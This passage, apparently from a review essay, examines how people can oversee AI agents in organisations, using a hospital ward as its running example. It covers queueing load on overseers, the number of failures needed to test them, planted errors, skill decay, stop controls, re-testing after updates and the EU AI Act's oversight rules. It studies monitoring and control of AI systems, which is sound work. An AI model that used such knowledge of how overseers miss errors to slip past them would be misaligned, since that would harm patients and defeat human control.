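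The committee was hopeful about transparency, which it said significantly compensates for the out-of-the-loop problem, but the tests that Skraaning and colleagues reviewed gave much weaker support for this. The committee also noted that much research on explanation serves a model's developers rather than the people who use it in practice.

Researchers still need to find out whether an agent's explanation matches its computation, and whether a closer match helps the person who reads it. Suppose the agent proposes blood cultures and gives the patient's temperature as the reason. Researchers could change the temperature to a normal one and rerun the agent several times, because its output varies. If it still proposed cultures, the temperature was not necessary for the proposal, although it could have been one of two sufficient reasons. Doctors could then review a mix of orders whose explanations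 had passed or failed this test, without being told which. If they caught as many errors with either kind, explanations that match the computation would be more useful to developers who investigate faults than to doctors who approve orders.

### Many agents and long tasks

A doctor who oversees one agent can decide when to look at it, but if she oversees twenty, their requests may set the pace of her work. Suppose each request takes her 4 minutes on average, and that the gaps between requests and the times needed to handle them are exponentially distributed, a common assumption in queueing theory. If requests occupy a share ρ of her time, a request waits on average 4ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes before she starts on it.

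With 7.5 requests an hour, she is busy half the time and a request waits 4 minutes. With 13.5 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time and a request waits 36 minutes, nine times as long for less than twice as many requests. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that she keeps up by reading less carefully. It also assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents that run on the same model might all need help with the same new laboratory form on the same morning.

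In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, most of them NASA staff, discuss a version of this problem in aviation, with electric aircraft that take off vertically. They expect that a person who oversees several aircraft will interact with them differently from a pilot or an airline dispatcher, and that the safety concerns will differ too. They found little research that would let designers fully predict the effect of changing people's roles, especially in unforeseen conditions. An experiment on the ward should vary the number of agents and, separately, how often they fail together, and should measure waiting times as well as missed errors.

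When an agent works on a long task, people also have to decide when to check its work. If an agent takes 100 important steps overnight, and each has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that no later step corrects, about 39% of nights will contain at least one such error (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Frequent reviews would catch the error sooner than a single review in the morning, but could use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

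A group at Penn State simulated a service that delivers cookies by drone, and varied when monitoring happens and how information is distributed across the team. A computer simulation can identify promising times for a check, but only a study with people can show whether they carry it out properly at four in the morning. Researchers could replay a run in which the agent misread a note early. Some doctors would review it only at the end, some every two hours, and some whenever the agent changed its plan. The researchers should count the later steps each doctor identifies as unsafe, because a doctor may correct the original mistake but leave its consequences uncorrected.

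### Teams across several organisations

Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch in which one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has the extra work of monitoring the other. The ward has this mismatch with a supplier it can't observe, because the supplier may update the model while the doctor is responsible for the order.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers that need different people. In real-time oversight, a doctor corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, a developer might look for drift across many cases and retrain the model. In compliance oversight, a hospital official might use patients' reports to require such a change. Gaube and colleagues support this division with argument and worked examples. Researchers still need to measure how quickly information moves between the layers, and the Medicare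 incident provides only one timeline.

The committee proposed a shared record in which users and supervisors would report erroneous or unexpected behaviour. A supplier with 40 hospital customers could test such a record by giving 20 of them, chosen at random, access to it. The supplier would then make a harmless but noticeable change to the agent in every hospital and measure how long it took staff on each ward, and separately someone with authority over the agent, to learn of the change. The sample would still be small, because the comparison is between 40 hospitals, however many doctors each one employs.

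### Testing people and AI together

Military equipment normally goes through development tests, then operational tests once the design has matured. The committee considered this reasonable for deterministic systems but unsustainable for software that contains AI and changes constantly. It recommended testbeds where researchers could swap data, algorithms and decision aids, and where people would repeat the tests after each meaningful update. The committee did not say which updates would count as meaningful, and that still has to be defined. It also thought that simulations without real-world uncertainty would miss a critical part of the problem, and suggested disaster management as a partial substitute for military operations.

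Aircraft certifiers face the same difficulty. Their safety analyses must describe how the crew will respond to a failure. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked standards committees to improve the treatment of human behaviour, but Neogi and colleagues report that the industry still has no established guidance on validating those descriptions. AI regulators have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gaube and colleagues say that the criteria for compliance are hard to turn into a test.

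Better recordings will help with part of this. The US Navy writes the code for two of its experimental systems, which lets researchers record screens, keystrokes, mouse movements and messages, according to *Addressing Challenges of Human AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (2025), slides from the US defence research centre SERC. The slides also recommend eye tracking, but Manzey and colleagues found that people can look at a reading without taking it in.

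Researchers also need to validate any such test. They could score twenty wards in a simulator, then count the errors each ward missed over the following six months. If the wards with good scores missed as many as the others, the simulator would not be measuring how well wards catch real errors. This comparison requires enough real failures to count, and getting them is the hardest part of testing people who work with a reliable system.

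### Sixty failures

Suppose doctors face 60 wrong orders from the agent and catch every one. Their true miss rate could still be above zero. If they miss a share *p* of wrong orders, the chance of catching 60 in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of wrong orders gives nearly the same answer, and this shortcut works whenever that number is large and the doctors miss none.

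If one order in 200 is wrong, about 12,000 orders will contain 60 wrong ones on average. To be 95% sure of getting at least 60, the hospital would have to plan for about 14,700 orders. If doctors miss one of the 60, the upper limit on their miss rate rises from about 5% to 7.7%.

The next table gives the smallest numbers that would support each claim with 95% confidence, if doctors miss nothing.

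| Claim about the miss rate | Wrong orders needed | Total orders if 1 in 200 is wrong | Total orders if 1 in 2,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 5,800 | 58,000 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 11,800 | 118,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 59,800 | 598,000 |

If the agent makes a tenth as many errors, testing its overseers takes ten times as many orders. The hospital would need just as many if it counted only the wrong orders that reach patients. If it found none in 12,000 orders, it could conclude that fewer than about 1 in 4,000 orders are wrong and get through. This matches the earlier result, because overseers who miss 5% of errors, when 1 in 200 orders is wrong, let through 1 wrong order in 4,000.

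Finding the failures takes time too. Someone other than the doctor has to establish which orders were wrong, and checking 12,000 orders at ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours. If the agent proposes 100 orders a day, collecting 12,000 takes four months. A supplier that updates the model every three months will have changed the system before the count is complete.

The calculation also assumes that each failure is an independent test of the doctors. Suppose six doctors meet ten wrong orders each, and results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction for clustered data then makes the 60 failures equivalent to about 32 independent ones and raises the upper limit to about 9%. Sixty versions of the same mistake would be even less informative, because they would show only that doctors catch that mistake.

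### Planted failures

Researchers can avoid this wait by planting failures. Putting 60 wrong orders among 1,200 cuts the number of cases they need to a tenth, but it also makes errors ten times as common as on the real ward, and people notice common errors more easily. In an experiment that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

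Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that a doctor who has just caught a planted error may also trust the agent less for the next hour. Both effects would make her look better in the test than she is on the ward. Other effects could make her look worse, or make the test unsafe. If she knows that some errors are staged, she may mistake a real one for part of the exercise. She may also reject sound orders to be on the safe side, so the researchers have to count those rejections too.

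Researchers could estimate the distortion by varying the error rate. Different groups of doctors could see one error in every 10, 50 or 200 orders. If the share they caught fell steadily as errors became rarer, the result from the first group would overstate the share doctors would catch when working with an agent that rarely makes errors. Researchers could also give each doctor a single planted error after a long run of sound orders. The error would then be unexpected, but collecting 60 observations would take 60 doctors.

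Researchers can also replay the agent's own past mistakes instead of inventing new ones. These errors are more realistic, but they can only include mistakes that somebody has already found. In a test with real patients, a colleague would have to intercept each planted order before a nurse acted on it. That colleague might also intercept natural errors, which would make the test ward safer than an ordinary ward.

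### An agenda for commanders

The committee said that many of its objectives apply outside the armed forces, and most of the studies above would make sense in a bank. But the agenda's military origin affected what it included. Several objectives concern enemies who attack an AI system or exploit its users' biases, which a hospital would worry about less than a defence department. None of the 57 titles mentions the people affected by a decision, such as patients or benefit claimants, although they may be the first to notice an error. The agenda also includes little about suppliers whose interests differ from their customers'.

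The committee was independent of its sponsor, and outside experts reviewed its work. It was less independent of the theories in its own field, because it adapted the diagram connecting its topics from Endsley's 2017 model of how people oversee autonomous systems. The agenda is a reasonable guide to what human factors specialists want to know, but it shouldn't count as further evidence for the model.

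### Quandt's objection

Quandt's (2023) review, which has the same title as the committee's report, *Human-AI Teaming*, starts from the committee's claim that a team's performance can't be predicted by adding up its members' individual performances. If that is true, he argues, the committee needed a theory of what a team requires beyond people and AI interacting, and it didn't provide one. The committee used "model" to mean a computational description, a list of elements and processes, and best practice, none of which explains teaming itself.

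Quandt also thinks the committee leaves too much out when it defines team members by what they do, know and contribute. He argues that a person who sits at a station and follows instructions, unaware of any shared goal, is not part of a team. Besides the sources the committee listed, uncertainty and bias may come from the team itself as its members adapt to one another. A team that improvises will sometimes behave unpredictably when nothing has gone wrong, so its members need some way to tell ingenuity from error.

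If the agent departs from its usual order of checks, the doctor needs to know whether it has found a reason to do so or has lost track of the task. A test that counts every departure as a failure would penalise useful adaptations.

His proposed condition for joint action is harder to accept. It would require an AI teammate to be aware of its task, aware that its human teammate is aware of theirs, aware that the teammate knows this, and so on without end. A nurse and a doctor coordinate well without meeting this condition. For the blood cultures, it is enough that the nurse has the instruction and the doctor knows she has it.

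Quandt wants a mathematical, behavioural and physical model of teams. William Lawless, who invited the review and annotated a draft of it, is working on the mathematics. *Interdependence Exposes the Limits of Classical Team Science* (Lawless, 2025) describes a "quantum-like" model that is still in development. Designers could use such a model if it predicted which of two teams would miss fewer errors. Cooke and colleagues took a more modest approach by introducing "teamness", which *Future of Team Research* (2024) presents as a way to describe teamwork by the many dimensions on which teams vary. A researcher could then measure how much the ward's members depend on the agent without first deciding whether it is a teammate.

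The National Academies committee defended the team metaphor against critics, including Shneiderman, by arguing that teammates don't need equal abilities or authority. It pointed out that soldiers have long worked with animals, and that people, search dogs and drones worked together after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. It also considered human-like features in AI misleading. The committee and Shneiderman disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since both want people to remain in control.

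### Whether people should oversee every decision

The committee assumed that people would have to direct and oversee AI. It gave legal and moral reasons for this, and added that people perform better when they are closely engaged. It also expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. Yet it acknowledged that decades of research had shown that people often struggle as overseers.

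Unlike the moral and legal reasons, the claim about novel situations depends on how capable the AI is. It has weakened since 2021, when the committee listed difficulty with natural language among the limits of AI. The CORA study showed that a person reviewing a very accurate system can lower the overall accuracy by rejecting a few right answers. So for some tasks, requiring a person to approve each decision may already do more harm than good, even if that person is competent and attentive.

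People may still contribute something that such tests don't measure. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. The study shows that pilots sometimes solve problems that designers did not anticipate, but it can't show how often pilots make a situation worse, because it included only successful interventions. The NASA paper notes how little data exists on what people do to keep ordinary operations safe, so nobody can say what a hospital would lose by removing people from its operations.

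With stronger systems, oversight could therefore move away from single outputs. A doctor might set the limits within which the agent can act, review a sample of its decisions, investigate unusual patterns and keep the power to stop it. This corresponds to Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer and requires different skills from signing orders. However, a review of monthly figures comes too late to help a patient who has a rare reaction on the second day.

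Gaube and colleagues list two open questions about when it is reasonable to assign oversight to people at all and what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable. The committee's agenda would not settle either question, because most of its objectives aim to improve human oversight and few would test whether a task needs it. A hospital could begin testing this with low-risk orders, such as repeat blood tests. It could randomly assign wards to approve each order in advance, audit a sample the next day, or let the agent act within fixed limits while a doctor watches for unusual patterns. It would need to compare the groups on harm to patients, staff time, and how well the doctors could still do the work after a year.

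## Using the evidence to design an AI system for an organisation

A hospital that wants its agent on the ward next year can't wait for a year-long comparison of wards. It has to use the existing evidence, which is better for some decisions than for others. It also has to make the decisions in the right order. For example, it can't work out what a doctor needs on her screen until it knows which parts of the work the agent will do.

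*A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes how American nuclear power stations could introduce digital technology to cut their running costs, and gives an order for the first few steps. Analysts first establish what the work demands. They then consider ways of dividing it between people and machines, examine how the two would depend on each other, and compare the trade-offs, often in a simulator. The argument for this order is mostly that each step supplies something the next one needs. The review doesn't show that following it made plants safer.

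A hospital also has to make decisions about staff, training and updates. The table lists all seven decisions in order.

| Decision | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the work | Observation of systems in use | Good that plans leave out real work; little on which method finds it best | Staff keep their own forms beside the new system |
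| Decide which stages the AI performs | Simulator experiments | Good for routine gains; weak on how much worse failures become | Doctors can't say what they would have ordered without the agent |
| Decide what the overseer sees and can stop | Trials with doctors, conceptual work | Mixed for explanations; little on stop controls | Doctors approve long summaries within seconds |
| Set staffing, authority and escalation | Accident investigations, records of use | Good on how oversight fails; weak on how many people it needs | Unread orders pile up, or reports of errors get no reply |
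| Train people and preserve skill | Observational studies in medicine and aviation | Moderate for a loss of unaided performance; weak on its cause and speed | Scores without the agent fall while scores with it hold steady |
| Test people and system together | Randomised experiments | Good that a person and an AI can do worse than the AI alone; little on whether test scores predict results on the ward | Doctors catch planted errors, but audits keep finding real ones they missed |
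| Monitor drift and re-test | Incident timelines, reasoning about learned models | Weak, with few measurements of people after an update | The agent's proposals change and nobody at the hospital knows why |

### Analysing the work as people do it

The hospital should send someone to watch several shifts, including a night and a weekend, before it specifies what the agent is for. The observer could record the work in a grid with a row for each situation and a column for each function, which cognitive work analysts call a contextual activity template. On a weekday morning, a doctor, two nurses and a pharmacist may all have a chance to notice a worrying result, but at three in the morning there may be only one nurse. The agent could therefore be most useful at night, when the ward also has the fewest people to catch its mistakes.

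Analysts can then break an important decision into steps, from noticing a problem to acting on it. Kovesdi reports that researchers did this for a safety-related upgrade at an American plant. They worked out which decisions operators would face in particular emergencies, and used those decisions to set the standard operators had to reach in tests of the new equipment. A hospital could decide, before it sees any supplier's product, that a doctor must notice a missing allergy before the first dose reaches the patient. If it waited until after the test, it would be tempted to choose a standard the product had already met.

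The studies at Duke show that written plans can omit work that a system depends on. They don't show that a formal grid reveals more than an experienced nurse with a notebook, so a small hospital could reasonably rely on the nurse.

### Deciding which stages the agent performs

Suppose the agent could either stop at analysis, explaining why a patient may be getting worse, or also propose orders. Simulator experiments suggest that proposing orders would save more time but might leave people less able to cope when the agent fails. We can't get figures for this ward from those experiments, so the numbers in this example are invented.

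With analysis only, the agent saves 2 minutes a case and doctors fail to catch 10% of its failures. If it proposes the action, it saves 5 minutes and they fail to catch 40%. Each uncaught failure costs 600 minutes. If the agent fails in a share *p* of cases, the average net saving per case in minutes is:

- analysis only: 2 − (0.10 × 600)*p* = 2 − 60*p*
- proposing the action: 5 − (0.40 × 600)*p* = 5 − 240*p*

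Proposing the action is better only if 180*p* is less than 3, which means the agent must fail in fewer than about 1.7% of cases. If the doctors lose skill after two years of accepting proposals and miss 60% of the agent's failures, the saving becomes 5 − 360*p* and the threshold falls to 1%.

| Cases in which the agent fails | Analysis only | Proposing, 40% uncaught | Proposing, 60% uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
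| 0.5% | 1.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.5% | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.2 |

With a failure rate of 1.5%, the hospital would at first be right to let the agent propose orders. Two years later the same arrangement would lose time, even though the agent had not got worse. Managers who looked only at the time doctors spent on each case would still see a saving of 5 minutes.

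The calculation assumes that doctors lose skill only if the agent proposes orders. If doctors who read its analysis also lost skill and missed 20% of failures, the threshold would be 1.25% instead of 1%. The threshold depends much more on how many minutes of staff time are assigned to each uncaught failure, and staff time is a poor measure of harm to a patient. If each uncaught failure counted as 6,000 minutes, the original threshold of 1.7% would fall below 0.2%. Showing that failures are this rare takes so many cases that the hospital should start by using the agent only for analysis, unless it has strong evidence about the failure rate.

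An acceptable average failure rate can also hide a group of patients for whom neither option works. Suppose the agent fails in 6% of cases involving pregnant patients, who make up 5% of the total, and in 0.5% of other cases. The overall rate is under 0.8%, well within the threshold. But for pregnant patients, using the agent only for analysis loses 1.6 minutes a case, and having it propose the action loses 9.4, so the ward should treat them without the agent.

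The hospital could also reverse the roles, so that the doctor writes her own orders and the agent warns her about possible mistakes. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM* that draws on lessons from aviation, advises designers to consider when an AI should monitor people, as a spelling checker does. The assistant in the Nairobi clinics worked this way, and clinicians who had it made fewer errors during real visits. This arrangement would probably save less time, but it keeps doctors in practice.

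A calculation in minutes omits harms that are hard to price. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol for including them, developed at the AI lab of the bank Santander. The protocol first requires a net benefit of at least 15%. It then gives a role separate scores from 0 to 1 for how much automation would erode unwritten knowledge, reduce resilience, create regulatory exposure and damage trust. If the score for knowledge or resilience is 0.70 or more, a person keeps the role. If the score for regulatory exposure is that high, the AI acts under supervision. If the score for damage to trust is that high, the AI assists while a person decides. A further check identifies roles with several scores just under 0.70.

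The formula for lost knowledge is 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3*I* + 0.3*C*, where κ is how easily staff could write the knowledge down, *I* is how irreversible its loss would be and *C* is how critical the role is. Suppose a hospital rates the job of spotting deterioration at 0.8 for *I* and 0.9 for *C*. If κ is 0.2, the score is 0.83 and the job stays with doctors. If someone argues that κ should be 0.6, the score falls to 0.67 and the job passes this check.

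The lab set the weights by internal consensus and applied the protocol to stylised roles, so nobody yet knows whether the protocol improves decisions. A hospital would learn more from the argument about κ than from the final score.

### What the overseer sees and can stop

Once the hospital has divided the work, it can decide what a doctor needs in order to check the agent's part. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so employing a reviewer is not enough. Their framework separates the task, in which the doctor and the agent treat a patient, from its oversight. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to act and intervene if necessary.

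The framework has five preconditions for this process, three for monitoring and two for intervening. The table applies them to the note about a severe penicillin reaction that the ward's agent left out after an update.

| Precondition | Question | What the doctor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does she have the right information? | Access to the original note as well as the summary |
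| Information detection | Will she notice it? | The note beside the proposed antibiotic, not on the fourth page |
| Information interpretation | Does she understand it? | Knowledge that the antibiotic is related to penicillin |
| Oversight capability | Is she able to act? | Permission to reject the order |
| Intervention feasibility | Will acting work in this situation? | A control that stops the dose before the nurse gives it |

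Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two overseers might leave the work to the other. They did not measure whether using the template helped overseers catch more errors, so their study is better evidence of which questions to ask than of how well the answers work.

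The hospital also has to decide what happens if the doctor does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person's involvement constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process runs by itself but she can change or stop the result. If the agent's orders wait for the doctor's signature, her involvement is constitutive. If they go through after ten minutes unless she objects, it is corrective. These arrangements are next to each other on the ten-level scale of automation, but if an emergency calls the doctor away, the first holds back every order and the second lets every order through.

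It is safer for an AI system to wait for approval when a wrong action would do more harm than a delay. A prescription for a new drug should need a signature, but a repeat blood test for a patient who is getting worse could go ahead unless someone objects. For an agent that works overnight, staff can also set limits in advance, such as a rule that it may never stop a drug. Baum and Laux count setting such limits as a form of corrective involvement if staff can inspect the results and revise the limits.

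They also argue that oversight is always corrective. A doctor who must sign each order is part of the process, not its overseer. If she has to both sign orders and oversee the process, they recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, or that the software show where her judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark.

One example is an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, a clinician may have learned the system's way of identifying danger, and she still uses it even when she overrides the system. This argument is conceptual, but a hospital could test it. If it is right, clinicians new to the system should catch some errors that experienced users miss.

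### Staffing, authority and escalation

Doctors need time to review the agent's orders as well as a good screen to review them on. For every shift, the hospital should name the doctor who reviews the orders and relieve her of enough other work, because otherwise she will spend less time on each order as the number grows. The accident investigations show how oversight fails when the people with authority lack time or information. They don't provide a formula for the number of reviewers, so the hospital will have to measure how long a proper review takes.

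The organisation should also name someone on each shift who can switch the agent off without asking a manager. Otherwise, a nurse who sees three wrong orders in an hour can report each one but can't prevent a fourth. Communications of the ACM cites the Tenerife airport disaster of 1977, in which junior crew members were reluctant to challenge their captain. The nurse may have to question both the agent and the doctor who signed its order, and the authority to pause the order would let her act before she has persuaded anyone that it's wrong.

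Faas and colleagues, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, describe four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. A hospital can give overseers the power and teach them the knowledge, but their self-control and intentions depend more on whether the job leaves them exhausted or bored.

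Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops wanted to have clear responsibilities, understand how the AI decided, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with other overseers. They felt better about looking for the AI's likely mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases than about checking every answer. The workshops are a good source of ideas for designing the job but weak evidence that these changes help people catch more errors. Doctors who must sign every order can't skip any, but the hospital could let them choose which cases to audit in depth.

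Each report of an error needs someone to answer it and a deadline for the answer. In a hospital, a pharmacist might have to answer within an hour and the supplier within two days. If the supplier missed its deadline, the hospital would suspend the function that the report was about. Managers should be wary if the number of reports falls. The agent may have improved, but staff may also have stopped expecting an answer, like the tutors whose comments almost never changed the learning assistant.

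### Keeping people able to check

These arrangements depend on the doctor being able to recognise a mistake. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an organisation could lose this ability through sensible choices. In the model, people look for errors with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. On the ward, the checker could be a second program that screens the agent's orders before the doctor sees them. Skill fades without practice, and practice takes time. Human skill adds less while a better checker is working, so the organisation sets aside less time for practice.

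The figures in the table come from their simulation. They are not measurements.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

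In this simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors over the long run than the one with the worst (8.8% against 15.0%), but more during interruptions (41.3% against 23.0%). This happens even though the managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of errors. A hospital that wants a minimum level of protection during interruptions therefore has to set it as a separate requirement. In the simulation, requiring the ability to catch at least half of errors at any time adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

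Retraining people after the checker fails comes too late for their first decisions. If people lose 10% of their capacity each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required capacity to remain good enough until then. Until the retraining takes effect, the hospital could tell doctors to query more of the agent's orders. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the detection rate of the best-checker organisation's staff from 21.5% to 50.6%.

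The colonoscopy study and research on pilots fit this account but don't prove it. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. In another study, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Neither study shows how much practice is enough.

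Regulators have set minimum amounts of practice for some jobs. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A hospital could require each doctor to assess ten patients a month before opening the agent's summary, and adjust that number based on how doctors perform in regular tests without the agent.

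It would also have to record whether doctors do this. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but in 2016 a government auditor found that the agency lacked a good way to find out how often they did.

Training should include failures from the beginning. An article in Communications of the ACM recommends showing new users examples of both correct and incorrect output, and points out that pilots train in simulators with planted faults. The results of the life-support experiments back up this advice.

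### Testing people and system together

Before doctors use the agent to treat patients, the hospital should test how they work with it in a simulated ward with planted errors. It should count both the wrong orders the doctors catch and the correct ones they reject.

Gan and Gan combine both counts into a standard measure of how well people tell good cases from bad ones:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases rejected)

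Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Doctors who catch 50% of wrong orders and reject 5% of sound ones have a *d*′ of 1.645. If the checking program helps them catch 91.1% and they still reject 5% of sound orders, their *d*′ is 2.993.

In the model, the squared *d*′ values of independent sources of evidence add together. The doctors' squared score rises from 2.71 to 8.96 with the program, so the program adds 6.25. The hospital can score the program alone on the same cases. If its squared score is also 6.25, the doctors are using all of its evidence. If it is 9, some of that evidence isn't improving the doctors' judgments, perhaps because they defer to the program or because its evidence overlaps with theirs. A later fall in the program's own score would reveal that it had stopped working well.

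The test needs many cases. With 100 wrong and 100 sound orders, the standard error of *d*′ is about 0.25 for doctors at this level. If they still reject 5% of sound orders, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. With a test of this size, the hospital could notice a large problem but would miss a gradual decline over a few months.

### Re-testing after updates

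The contract should oblige the supplier to announce each update and let the hospital try it before it reaches the ward. The hospital can keep a fixed set of past cases and run the old and new versions on them. Because the agent's output varies between runs, the hospital should also run the old version twice. If two runs of the old version propose different orders in 4% of cases, and the old and new versions differ in 11%, the update has probably changed the agent's behaviour. Doctors should then examine the cases where the two versions differ. If the changes affect what doctors need to check, the hospital should repeat the joint test with planted errors.

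A fixed set of cases won't reveal drift from new patients or laboratory methods, so the hospital also needs a regular sample of recent cases, including patients for whom the agent proposed nothing. Software logs can show how long doctors take to approve orders. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests looking for automation bias in such data and then changing the interface or the workflow. A quick approval may also mean that the order was obviously right, so the hospital should compare approval times for orders that later proved right with those for orders that proved wrong.

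These recommendations are based mostly on reasoning. A hospital could keep the old version available for a few weeks so that it can switch back if the new one causes problems.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these decisions a legal matter for systems it classes as high-risk, including many in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider, here the agent's supplier, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to:

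- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Hospitals now have more time to prepare for the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

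In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it deals with the causes. The supplier must make it possible for doctors to stay aware of the bias, but the hospital controls their working conditions, which can also cause it. It would also be difficult to prove that the bias affected a decision, because often nobody knows what the right decision was. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

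The rest of Article 14 is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor can quickly confirm that there is a stop button and that doctors have attended a course, but a ward could have both and still catch no errors. An experiment can show whether doctors catch errors, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply to another ward. It is also unclear whether the hospital would have to repeat the experiment after every update or change of staff. The paper suggests combining the methods, for instance by using an experiment when the checklist is inconclusive.

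Without an agreed standard for "effective", almost any arrangement could count as compliant. That would help an organisation that wants to do as little as possible, but leave a careful small company unsure whether it had done enough.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) cites a concern that mandatory human oversight may be fundamentally incompatible with agents designed to act independently. The conflict is greatest if oversight means approving each step. Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 as requiring corrective oversight, which would allow agents to act within limits if staff can stop them. But limits alone might not be enough, because Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is running.

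### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents, including passed and proposed laws, official guidance and manuals. He concluded from the research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and shifts the blame from the officials who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

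One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that mustn't change any is useless. In Detroit, after a wrong facial-recognition match led to a man's arrest, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. A supplier could likewise advertise that its agent is better than doctors, and then point out after an error that a doctor signed the order.

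Green proposes that government agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. He does not want governments to abandon human involvement or ban algorithms altogether.

Some evidence is more favourable to human oversight than Green's conclusion suggests. Allegheny's call screeners and the doctors in the CORA study both resisted some of their systems' errors. But the doctors corrected only about a third of the errors, so their oversight was far from reliable protection.

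Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that oversight can become symbolic, but they treat this as a risk that better information, authority and organisation can reduce. They also see oversight as one of several layers of protection. Baum and Laux offer another possible answer, which is that a rule that only requires a person to take part in the decision can lead to approval without real checking, whereas Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The two replies are not independent, because Baum and Laux are both among Gaube's co-authors. Both replies also depend on someone being able to test whether oversight works, which Langer and colleagues show is difficult.

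Green's alternative faces the same difficulty, because the public would need the results of such tests to judge an agency's case. But it requires the agency to produce the evidence before anyone relies on the system. A hospital could adopt this rule for itself. In the invented example, the agent that proposed orders was worth having partly because doctors caught 60% of its failures. If nobody has tested whether they do, the hospital should repeat the calculation assuming that doctors catch none. With a failure rate of 1.5%, the agent would then lose 4 minutes a case, and it would save time only if it failed in fewer than about 0.8% of cases.
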